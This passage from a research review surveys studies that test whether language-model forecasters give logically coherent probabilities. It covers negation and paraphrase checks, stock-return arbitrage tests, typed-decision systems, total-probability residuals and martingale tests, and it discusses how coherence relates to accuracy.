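o1-mini failed the paraphrase check about as often as the negation check, with nearly the same average profit. The paraphrase check requires no logic beyond recognising the same question, so o1-mini's negation failures may have come mostly from sensitivity to wording. If its answers shift this much whenever the wording changes, they will miss the negation rule by a similar amount even if it treats opposites correctly. For GPT-4o on the 2028 questions, the average profit was 0.033 for negation and 0.014 for paraphrases, so negation did add error beyond the effect of rewording.

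The failure rates for "consequence" and "and" are low partly because these rules only set limits on the answers, while most of the others require an exact equality. The columns for the two models cover different questions, so they don't show that GPT-4o was the more coherent model.

### Does coherence predict accuracy?

If more coherent forecasters were reliably more accurate, a coherence test could substitute for an accuracy test when the outcomes are years away. Paleka and colleagues looked for this link by comparing each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score on resolved questions. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

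| Check | Profit, market questions | Profit, news questions | Sampling score, market questions | Sampling score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
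| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Coherence and accuracy are logically linked to some degree. By de Finetti's second definition, for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower squared error whatever happens. But the guaranteed gain is small. Moving forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the average Brier score by 0.0025. A correlation as high as 0.92 needs another explanation, such as a common cause of both coherence and accuracy.

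The correlations are also uncertain because they come from few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues tested fifteen and dropped any that did worse than always answering 50%, because weak models that fail at everything would have inflated the correlations. That left at most fourteen. With fourteen independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.81, and one of 0.92 has an interval from about 0.76 to 0.97. The real uncertainty is larger, because several of the forecasters are the same model with and without written reasoning, and because 0.92 is the highest of the forty correlations for single checks. The correlation can also depend heavily on which of the two measures is used. For the total probability check on market questions, the same answers give 0.20 with one and 0.77 with the other.

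The conditional checks nevertheless stand out in both sets of questions, plausibly because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything fails them. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a forecaster passes the negation, paraphrase and total probability checks. Working through the other rules shows that it passes seven of the ten, failing only "but", where 0.5 would have to equal 0.5 + 0.5, and the two conditional checks, where 0.5 × 0.5 would have to equal 0.5. A model that stays close to 50% can therefore score well on most of the checks while forecasting badly. On news questions, the three checks it fails have the three highest correlations under the profit measure. The pattern is weaker on market questions, where the correlation for "but" is only 0.20.

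General ability could explain why coherence and accuracy are correlated, since a better model may have more of both. Paleka and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, for comparison. The forecasters' error rates on its college-level questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The combined coherence scores correlated more strongly, at 0.62 to 0.85 on market questions and 0.49 to 0.66 on news questions. This suggests that coherence reflects something about forecasting that a knowledge test misses, but with so few forecasters the difference could be chance. MMLU is also an imperfect measure of general ability. Differences in training data complicate any comparison across models, because a strong model with older data can have a worse Brier score than a weaker model that knows more recent news.

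Comparing a single model before and after training avoids some of these problems. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on about 50,000 forecasting questions made from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not coherence. The model became more accurate, and its long-term forecasts also became much more coherent on Paleka and colleagues' checks.

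This is better evidence of a link than the correlations, because the model's size and original training stayed the same. The link seems weaker in the other direction. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to satisfy particular rules, its accuracy did not reliably improve (discussed in a later section). A low violation score is therefore a reasonable sign of a good forecaster only among models that have not been tuned to pass the checks.

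### Why Prophet Arena found so little incoherence

A year later, a larger benchmark seemed to contradict these results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, which collects questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The paper's main analysis covers 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. An event can have many possible outcomes, such as one for each team that might win a championship.

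Yang and colleagues calculated two coherence scores for 21 model settings. The first covers events where exactly one of the outcomes can occur, and is the share of these events whose probabilities add up to 1 within a small tolerance. Every setting scored between 0.993 and 0.996. The second covers chains of outcomes in which each implies the next. For example, if bitcoin ends 2026 above $220,000, it also ends the year above $200,000, so the higher threshold can't have the higher probability. This score is the share of neighbouring pairs whose probabilities are in the right order, and it ranged from 0.901 for Grok-3-Mini to 0.999 for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. They concluded that these abilities are largely mature for most models.

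The Prophet Arena prompt explains the difference from the earlier failure rates. It lists all the outcomes of an event and asks for their probabilities in one answer. This is a joint query, the format that also removed nearly all the incoherence in the census and stock-return studies. The prompt also includes the latest market price of each outcome, and traders have a motive to keep those prices roughly consistent. A model could score well on both measures by copying the prices with small changes.

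For some models, the chains were less consistent than the totals. GPT-4o, which scored 0.994 on totals, put about 7% of neighbouring thresholds in the wrong order even though it could see the whole list. Its failure rate on the "consequence" check for the 2028 questions, where it saw each question separately, was also 7%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Yang and colleagues count any reversal, while Paleka and colleagues ignore small ones. But the chains show that "consequence" is an easy rule for most models in either format, so the two studies differ mainly on sums.

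Another experiment by Yang and colleagues offers indirect evidence of incoherence. For 100 of the events, they asked five models for the probability of "no" as well as "yes", and averaged the "yes" answer with 1 minus the "no" answer. The Brier score changed for all five models, which could not have happened if the two answers had always added up to 1, because the average would then have equaled the original "yes" answer. The score improved for four models. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 0.173 to 0.165 and GPT-5's from 0.165 to 0.158, while Llama 4 Scout's rose from 0.196 to 0.203. Noise between runs could account for part of these changes. Yang and colleagues interpret the result as support for the view that models lean too far toward "yes".

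### Checks from 2026

More recent models still give conflicting probabilities for opposite questions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested pairs of statements and their negations on Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, and on Jev, a specialised decision model. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.122 for Qwen and 0.064 for Jev. By this measure, Qwen did no better than GPT-4 did on a different set of questions in 2023, although Fluri and colleagues took medians over several runs, which gave GPT-4 an advantage.

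The two models made different kinds of error, which their averages don't show. The Qwen model missed by more than 0.1 on only 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev, but those misses must have averaged at least 0.28 for its overall average to reach 0.122. It put a statement and its negation on the same side of 50% in 57 pairs, compared with 32 for Jev. A user who asks only one question from a pair can't tell whether the model's two answers would be inconsistent.

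The method used to obtain the probabilities also affected the result. When *Beyond Calibration* took the Qwen model's probabilities from the first token of its answer instead of its written figure, the average error rose to 0.293. The probabilities for the two sides of a question should sum to 1, but the written ones summed to 1.054 on average and the token ones to 0.736. The choice of method can therefore determine whether a test finds a model's combined probabilities too high or too low.

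Access to current news does not remove the problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used questions from May to July 2026 to test a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that searches for articles before it answers. Before any repair, the root-mean-square miss was about 0.22 for an event and its opposite, and about 0.47 for lists of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must occur. But the forecaster searched separately for each question, so it may have read different articles about an event and its opposite. Some of the mismatch could therefore come from differences in information, like the receipt that appeared in only one of the umbrella-shop prompts.

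## Betting tests on complete sets of constructed events

Paleka and colleagues used a language model to write their linked questions, so some questions may not have had the intended logical relation, and they tested only the ten rules they had chosen. A researcher can avoid both problems by listing every outcome that matters and building the events from that list. The researcher then knows exactly how the events are logically related and can test all the relations together in one calculation.

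### Building the events

Andrews and Sarkar build their events from the four return ranges introduced earlier (below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more standard deviations). Any selection of ranges makes an event. Excluding the selections of none and all four, there are 14 events: four single ranges, six pairs and four sets of three. For example, the event "the return does not fall below −1" consists of the top three ranges.

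The probabilities of these 14 events must obey many rules. Each of the seven pairs of opposites must add up to 1, the four single ranges must add up to 1, and every larger event must equal the sum of its ranges. The linear program described earlier needs only the table of which ranges belong to which event, so Andrews and Sarkar don't have to decide which rules to test. It finds a guaranteed profit if the answers break any rule, including rules that involve many events at once.

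Andrews suggests building events the same way on other subjects, for example by combining rain in Boston, rain in New York and at least an hour of sun in Boston. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, from which a researcher could form 254 events. Four days of stock returns have 256 possible outcomes and far more events than anyone could ask about, so Andrews and Sarkar use only a selection of events for longer periods. The calculation is manageable on a small grid but can become too slow when many statements have arbitrary logical connections. Dragonevskiy notes that checking the full coherence of such statements is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every large case.

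### Fifteen models on a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, giving 100 stock-days. In each query of the basic test, they showed a model the 60 past returns without the stock's name and asked for the probability of one event. Across all experiments, 15 models answered 365,100 queries. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 345,500 of them. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for most of their work partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. OpenAI had also released it before the first date in the sample, so its training data were unlikely to contain the outcomes.

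In the basic test, the mean arbitrage profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.0021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. On an average stock-day, at least one of the 14 probabilities therefore had to change by about 0.2 percentage points to make the set coherent. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain this inconsistency, but it would hardly matter for most purposes.

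All the other models were less coherent, including several from the much newer GPT-5.6 and Claude families. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest mean profit, 0.1994, almost a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B. Making Mistral's answers coherent would typically require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points, enough to alter many decisions.

Accuracy varied much less than coherence, with Brier scores ranging from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had a statistically clear difference in coherence, compared with 32 for accuracy.

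The narrow range of Brier scores probably reflects how unpredictable daily returns are. If returns followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the standard deviation of the past 60 days, a forecaster who knew this distribution exactly would still score about 0.205 on the 14 events. Because skill can improve the score so little, even very different models will get similar scores. Accuracy might vary much more on a more predictable subject.

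The models that were more coherent also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. This link exists partly because making incoherent answers coherent is guaranteed to improve accuracy, as described in the previous section. For Mistral Small 3.2, that correction would lower the average Brier score by at least about 0.003, a seventh of the range between models. The rest of the link may reflect general ability. The accuracy figures are less reliable than the coherence figures, because the training data of several models extend past the sample dates and may include some of the outcomes.

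For their long-range test, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's one-day return on the first trading day after a gap of two, five or ten years, assuming the stock was still listed. The mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, each more than three times the mean profit for the next day.

### Why noise is not the main cause

GPT-OSS-120B, the model mentioned earlier, gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of the questions, so noise can't explain much of its incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar confirmed this by averaging up to five answers to each question before calculating the profit, which fell only modestly.

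In the earlier example of a particularly bad stock-day, the model's probabilities for the two adjacent ranges and their combination were 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, which equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model seems to have counted how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range and used the share as its forecast, but 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. If so, the contradiction came from a miscount rather than from conflicting views about the stock.

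The effect of changing the prompt also fits this explanation. The answers became more coherent when the prompt listed how many of the 60 returns had fallen in each range. They became much less coherent when it told the model to count the returns itself and then apply its judgement, perhaps because that judgement varied between sessions.

### Links across stocks and days

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two stocks, A and B, in the same prompt. This alone made its answers about a single stock less coherent than in the basic test. They then added 16 questions that each combined a range for A with a range for B. The answers to these must fit the earlier ones. For instance, the probability that A's return is below −1 must equal the sum of the four probabilities that A's return is below −1 and B's is in a given range. The extra questions raised the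 mean profit by 0.0024, and questions that linked the returns on several days also raised it.

Some increase was expected, because adding events can never reduce the arbitrage profit. To remove this effect, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of the same size. Each set had the four ranges for one stock and four combinations with the other stock. In a "linked" set, the four combinations divided up a single range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In a "dispersed" set, each combination belonged to a different range. The mean profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

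Errors of the same size would produce a larger profit in the linked sets than in the dispersed sets, so the difference in profit doesn't show that the model reasons worse about linked events. In a dispersed set, a combination only has to be no more probable than the range it belongs to, and an answer can be several points off without breaking that rule. In a linked set, the four combinations must match the range exactly, so almost any error shows up. The comparison shows that a test with few links can miss errors that a test with more links would detect.

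### Company names, headlines and irrelevant remarks

Naming the company made the answers slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline about it made them much less so. Every query about the same stock and day included the same headline, so differences in information between queries can't explain the drop in coherence.

Andrews and Sarkar also tested the effect of adding each of seven remarks that should have had little or no bearing on the forecast, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". At least six of the seven clearly increased incoherence, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The largest increases came from a remark that the user was feeling really optimistic and from one that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

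A slight pull toward 70% would produce an increase this large. Suppose a model moves every answer 5% of the way toward 0.7. The probabilities of the four single ranges then add up to 0.95 × 1 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 1.09 instead of 1. A bettor who sells a quarter of a bet on each range is sure to make 0.09/4, or about 0.022, which is ten times the mean profit in the basic test.

The gut-feeling remark is a less fair test than the others, however, because its 70% refers to whichever event the query asks about. The model is therefore told in one session that an event has a 70% chance and in another that the opposite event does. A forecaster that gave even a little weight to the user's opinion would have different evidence in each session and could reasonably give answers that don't fit together. The remark about the phone battery would not justify such inconsistency.

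### Asking about all the events at once

When Andrews and Sarkar listed all 14 events in random order in a single prompt, the remaining incoherence was close to zero, about as large as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped. But when they paired events that were neither opposites nor contained in one another, the answers were less coherent than in separate queries. The model seems to make its answers agree only when it sees closely related questions together, since answering several questions at once did not by itself improve coherence.

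Nearly all of these variations used GPT-OSS-120B, and all were about stock returns. A less coherent model might respond differently to a headline or a full list of events, and the ranking of the 15 models might change with another prompt. The 0.0021 figure applies only to these 14 events, and adding more events could have raised it but not lowered it.

### Separate conversations and single dialogues

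*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested whether the benefit of visible answers extends to questions about politics, technology and the economy. The study used 30 small sets of related questions, ten for each of three rules, instead of a complete grid. Some sets paired an event with its opposite, others reworded a question, and the rest tested whether the probabilities for six thresholds were in the right order. For example, one set covered whether Nvidia's share price would close below $150, $140 and so on down to $100 on any day in 2026.

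The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the sets failed for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but only a 60% chance that it would control at least 70%.

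The failure rates dropped sharply when the researchers asked the questions in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. Gemini then failed 10% of the sets and Gemma failed one of the 30. This matches the pattern in the stock study, even though the models and subjects were different and the models answered one question at a time.

The failure rates for separate conversations are hard to interpret on their own, because *From Prompts to Posteriors* counted any violation, however small. One reversal among the 15 pairs in a set of six thresholds was enough to fail the whole set. The paper's settings also allowed answers to vary randomly, and it did not measure how much this variation contributed to the failure rate. At least one of the rewordings also changed the meaning, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. These problems matter less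 when comparing the two formats, because both used the same questions and criteria.

The study also examined Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities after new evidence. It found that models made large errors when they had to answer without reasoning first. Recent models that could reason first came close to the correct results in simple problems, and Gemini did so even in harder ones when it could run code.

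A model can also contradict itself when only the form of the question changes. Dragonevskiy tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on linked statements about capitals, mountains, rivers and invented objects. When all the questions had the same format, the median arbitrage profit was at most 0.024. A bettor could make more by betting on the same statement in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The average profit from these bets was 0.02 to 0.15, depending on the model. The largest model's two answers differed by more than 50 percentage points for 13% of the statements.

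Low scores within one format were also partly misleading. The largest model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for almost everything, even for statements about invented objects, where it had no basis for such confidence. Such answers can easily satisfy many of the rules without being informative. Dragonevskiy also found that some apparent contradictions came from the test software. Comparing the formats revealed that, in one early run, the letter for an answer option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's answers.

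### Systems that return a decision with a probability

Some newer systems, which the industry calls typed-decision models, take a text and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Other software can then act on these probabilities, for example by sending a case to a person when the probability is too low. Two studies from September 2026 tested whether such systems are coherent.

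*Beyond Calibration*, whose results on negation appeared in the previous section, asked TypeSafe's system Jev ten questions about each of 160 texts. Each text had three possible labels, exactly one of which was right. For a pair of sentences, for instance, the labels were that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Nine of the questions asked, for each label, whether it was right, whether it was wrong, and whether one of the other two was right. The tenth asked Jev to choose among all three.

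Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14 and was more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. A bettor who sold a third of a bet on each label would have made about 0.047 per text. That is over 20 times the mean profit against GPT-OSS-120B in the basic stock test, though the questions were too different for a strict comparison. Noise was a minor factor, since it would produce only about a fifth of the average gap between 1 and the sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation.

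Jev's yes-or-no probabilities tended to be too high, which the researchers could see without knowing any of the correct labels. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so coherent probabilities for single labels must average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.38. When Jev had to choose among the three labels, its probabilities always added up to 1, but they differed from its yes-or-no probabilities by 0.09 on average. A user who compares a probability from one kind of question with a threshold set for the other could therefore make the wrong decision.

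Sending all ten questions in one request did not reduce Jev's average miss on negations. TypeSafe hasn't published how Jev works, but this result would make sense if Jev, unlike a language model, answers each question without using the others. Asking questions together therefore doesn't guarantee coherence in every kind of system.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested Jev and an open system called Laya on 2,500 texts sorted into broad categories and narrower labels. Joy asked each system for the probabilities of the broad categories and, separately, of all the narrow labels. A category's probability should equal the sum of its labels' probabilities. Joy measured the mismatch as the share of probability that would have to move between categories for the two sets of answers to agree.

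Joy also asked for the probabilities of the labels within each category, assuming the category was correct. Multiplying each of these by its category's probability gives a second, indirect estimate for every narrow label. If the answers were coherent, this would equal the direct estimate. The table shows the mismatch between categories and how often the most probable label was correct under each method. TREC contains factual questions, and the other two datasets contain requests to digital assistants.

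| Dataset | Categories and labels | System | Mismatch | Correct, direct | Correct, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 and 50 | Jev | 0.22 | 72.2% | 60.4% |
| TREC | 6 and 50 | Laya | 0.42 | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| CLINC150 | 10 and 150 | Jev | 0.35 | 91.0% | 68.1% |
| CLINC150 | 10 and 150 | Laya | 0.59 | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| MASSIVE | 18 and 60 | Jev | 0.26 | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| MASSIVE | 18 and 60 | Laya | 0.69 | 23.8% | 33.0% |

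The indirect method made Jev less accurate and Laya more accurate on all three datasets. Laya had great difficulty with long lists of labels, so shorter lists may have helped it. Reordering the options changed Laya's direct choice in 62% to 77% of comparisons, compared with 6% to 20% for Jev. Jev handled the long lists well but often chose the wrong broad category.

Some of Jev's mismatch came from the names of the categories. For the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev gave the correct label, paying a bill, a probability of 1 when it chose among all 150 labels. When it chose among the broad categories, it favoured "utility", a natural word for an electricity company. But CLINC150 files bill payments under "banking", to which Jev gave a probability of 0, so the indirect probability of the correct label was also 0. Joy's question about categories listed only their names,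 not the labels in each, so Jev could have understood "banking" differently from the dataset. In that case, its answers need not have contradicted each other. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the stock-return test, where numbers define the ranges, or in *Beyond Calibration*, where every question repeated the definitions of the three labels.

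## Tests of conditional probabilities and of belief updating

The questions in the stock-return tests listed every possible outcome. In many practical problems, though, the probability of an event depends on something hidden, such as whether a news source is careful or which part of a machine has failed, and a forecaster must judge the hidden factor from evidence. Potash tested seven frontier models on such problems in October 2026. For each problem, a model gave the probability of an event X, the probability of each possible state z of the hidden factor, and the probability of X if z is true. By the law of total probability, P(X) must equal the sum of P(z) × P(X if z) over all the states.

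Potash wanted to know whether ordinary language models give the same answer when they estimate a probability directly as when they average over possible explanations. The motivation was Scientist AI, a system from the research organisation LawZero that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. Scientist AI can answer either way, and its training, unlike that of ordinary models, penalises conflicts between the explanations' probabilities.

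### Judging a hidden factor from records

One problem asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. In the prompt, 30% of such claims are true and 65% of news sources are careful. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt also gives three sources' track records and current reports. From this information, one can calculate a probability of 0.307 that the plant will close and 0.258 that one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The probability of closure is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These probabilities are consistent because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

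A model answered the five questions about this problem in separate queries that all contained the same records. Other problems asked whether a pump with one of three possible faults would fail within 30 days, or whether several linked claims about invented publishers and authors were all true. Most kinds of problem had a full version, which stated every probability, and a qualitative version, which used phrases such as "most sources are careful".

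Potash measures a mismatch by its residual, which is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the sum. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). If a model put the probability of the plant's closure at 0.40 but its other answers implied 0.307, the residual would be about 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Like the market-maker measure, this scale gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1, so a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%.

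### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

To find out how much of the mismatch was noise, Potash gave the models 57 of the problems in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Residuals of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 for one problem would suggest noise, because they scatter around a value near zero. Residuals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 would show a conflict that rewording does not remove.

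The calculation uses 83 checks, since some problems have two hidden factors. If r̄ is a check's average residual over the three wordings, then

- noise² = the average, over all checks, of the variance between wordings,
- persistent² = the average of r̄² over all checks, minus noise² / 3.

The subtraction is necessary because averaging three noisy residuals still leaves a third of the noise variance, which would make even a coherent model appear inconsistent. Potash sets negative results to zero. The models answered each wording only once, so the noise estimate includes run-to-run noise as well as the effect of rewording.

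| Model | Mean residual | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
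| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The mean residual is the average size of the mismatch on 90 problems in the first wording, including noise. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, it corresponds to 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The persistent figure is a root mean square, which gives large mismatches more weight, so it can exceed the mean residual. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly coherent on most problems and far off on a few.

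Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same mean residual and similar noise, but Gemini's persistent incoherence was more than twice as large. Averaging several answers would therefore remove most of GLM's mismatch but leave much of Gemini's. The interval for persistent incoherence excludes zero for only four models: Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, at a much lower level, GPT-6.1 Sol. Persistent incoherence made up only about a quarter of the total squared residual for Haiku and Gemini, compared with 44% for DeepSeek. The wide intervals also make the ranking uncertain. Opus has the lowest estimate, zero, but its true figure could be higher than GPT-6.1 Sol's.

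Most of the persistent incoherence varied from problem to problem. On average, Haiku's direct answers were 0.14 above the figures its other answers implied, and Gemini's were 0.11 below. These average gaps are small compared with the differences between problems, so adding a fixed correction to a model's answers would not help much.

### Where the failures arise

The models had almost no trouble with full versions of the source and fault problems, where the mean residual was at most 0.055. These problems are calculations, and a model that gets every answer right is automatically coherent. On qualitative fault problems, six of the seven models had mean residuals between 0.04 and 0.11, which suggests that turning words into numbers was not the main difficulty either. The largest mismatches came from qualitative problems about linked claims, where the event happens only if every claim is true.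 On these problems, the mean residual was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The simpler rules held well. The probabilities of a hidden factor's states typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. This was much closer than in the studies of future events, where most prompts gave no figures for calculating an answer.

A separate group of problems concerned cause and effect. In one, technicians had charged 300 batteries either slowly or fast. They had used slow charging mostly on batteries from an older production line, which kept their capacity better under slow charging than those from the newer line. Among the slowly charged batteries, 67.35% had kept their capacity. If the technicians had charged every battery slowly, the figure would have been 60.5%, because more of the slowly charged batteries would have come from the newer line. DeepSeek gave 67.35% for the second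 figure, although its own answers about the two lines implied 60.5%. GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging. Otherwise, all seven models' answers to these problems were almost perfectly coherent.

### Residuals, errors and reasoning length

Potash could calculate the true probability for every problem and so compare coherence with accuracy. Within each model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the residual was larger (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). For most models, the average error was two to five times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1.

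This correlation is partly mechanical, because if the direct answer and the implied one are 0.6 apart in log-odds, at least one of them must be 0.3 or more from the truth. Combining full and qualitative versions of the problems probably strengthens it. Across all the models, the direct answers' average error was 0.09 on full versions and 0.69 on qualitative ones. Residuals were also larger on qualitative versions, so the correlation would be positive even if residuals did not predict error within either group. Some of the error on qualitative problems comes from models reading "usually" as a different number from the one Potash had in mind.

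A large residual is still a useful warning, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the implied figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Across all problems, the implied figure was closer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so breaking a question into parts did not generally help.

Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two models with the lowest mean residuals wrote the least, and DeepSeek wrote about 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. This comparison is weak because the models differ in many other ways and Potash could not run them all at the same effort setting. Comparing a model's answers to three wordings of the same problem is more informative, since the difficulty stays the same. Answers to the wording that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less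 coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 and every interval including zero. A trial that deliberately set the amount of reasoning would be a stronger test.

### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

A coherence test can compare a model's estimates about a patient with and without a fact from the patient's records. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short description of a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a condition. They then asked how likely the patient was to fall into each category of another attribute, and how likely the condition would be in each case. Coherent answers satisfy the rule that Potash checked, which Yamin and colleagues call the law of iterated expectation.

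The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in children. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task. They divided each mismatch by the stated probability and compared the typical result with that of random forests, a standard statistical prediction method. They had fitted the forests separately to the true probabilities with and without the extra attribute, so the forests' estimates did not match exactly either. No language model was consistently the best, and the language models' mismatches were typically much larger than the forests'. Noise may explain part of this difference, because repeated answers about the same patient had an average standard deviation of about 0.1.

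In separate sessions, the models also had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. This let Yamin and colleagues test whether the stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind the decisions, without assuming how the model values each outcome. If a stated probability contains all the model's information about the patient's condition, also using the model's decision should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of this requirement, which means the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities left out.

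For most models, the decision added a modest amount of information beyond the stated probability. Including it reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the others. Some of this gain could also come from noise in the stated probabilities, because a decision from another session gives a second reading of the model's view. For example, a model's stated probability might be 0.5 in one session but average 0.6 across sessions.

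Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shift steadily in one direction as the stated probability rises. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly broke the pattern. So the stated probabilities, though not jointly coherent, predicted the decisions to a useful degree. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on the test of the law of iterated expectation.

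These two findings are compatible, because the decision tests depend only on the order of the stated probabilities and on which patients receive the same probability. A model that acted sensibly on the true risk but always reported the square root of that risk would pass both decision tests. For two equally common groups of patients with risks of 4% and 64%, it would report 0.2 and 0.8. For a patient who might belong to either group, the risk is 34%, and the model would report 0.58, well above 0.5, the average of 0.2 and 0.8.

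### The martingale property

The same law applies when the extra fact is evidence that will arrive later. Suppose a doctor estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of having an infection and orders a test, which the doctor thinks has a 25% chance of coming back positive. A positive result would raise the chance of infection to 90%, and a negative result would lower it to 10%. The weighted average of the two possible later estimates is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, which matches the doctor's current estimate.

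In general, a forecaster's expectation today must equal the expected value of their expectation tomorrow. A doctor who expects their estimate to be 40% tomorrow, on average, should already say 40%. The estimate may change a great deal when evidence arrives, but the expected change must be zero. Forecasts that obey this rule form a martingale.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this idea to predictions that models make from examples in a prompt. They describe a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have finished. A company could ask a model to predict the next patient's result directly, or have it invent results for other patients first. The invented results contain no new information, so they should not change the prediction on average.

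In the simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of coin flips to continue. After seeing 50 real flips, most models behaved much like a Bayesian statistician when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often did not. When they generated 100 more, their predictions drifted more often. The models did worse with numbers from a normal distribution, where only GPT-3.5 stayed close to the Bayesian standard. Both GPT models also deviated from it in a test with written patient records. Falck and colleagues concluded that this kind of learning from examples is not Bayesian.

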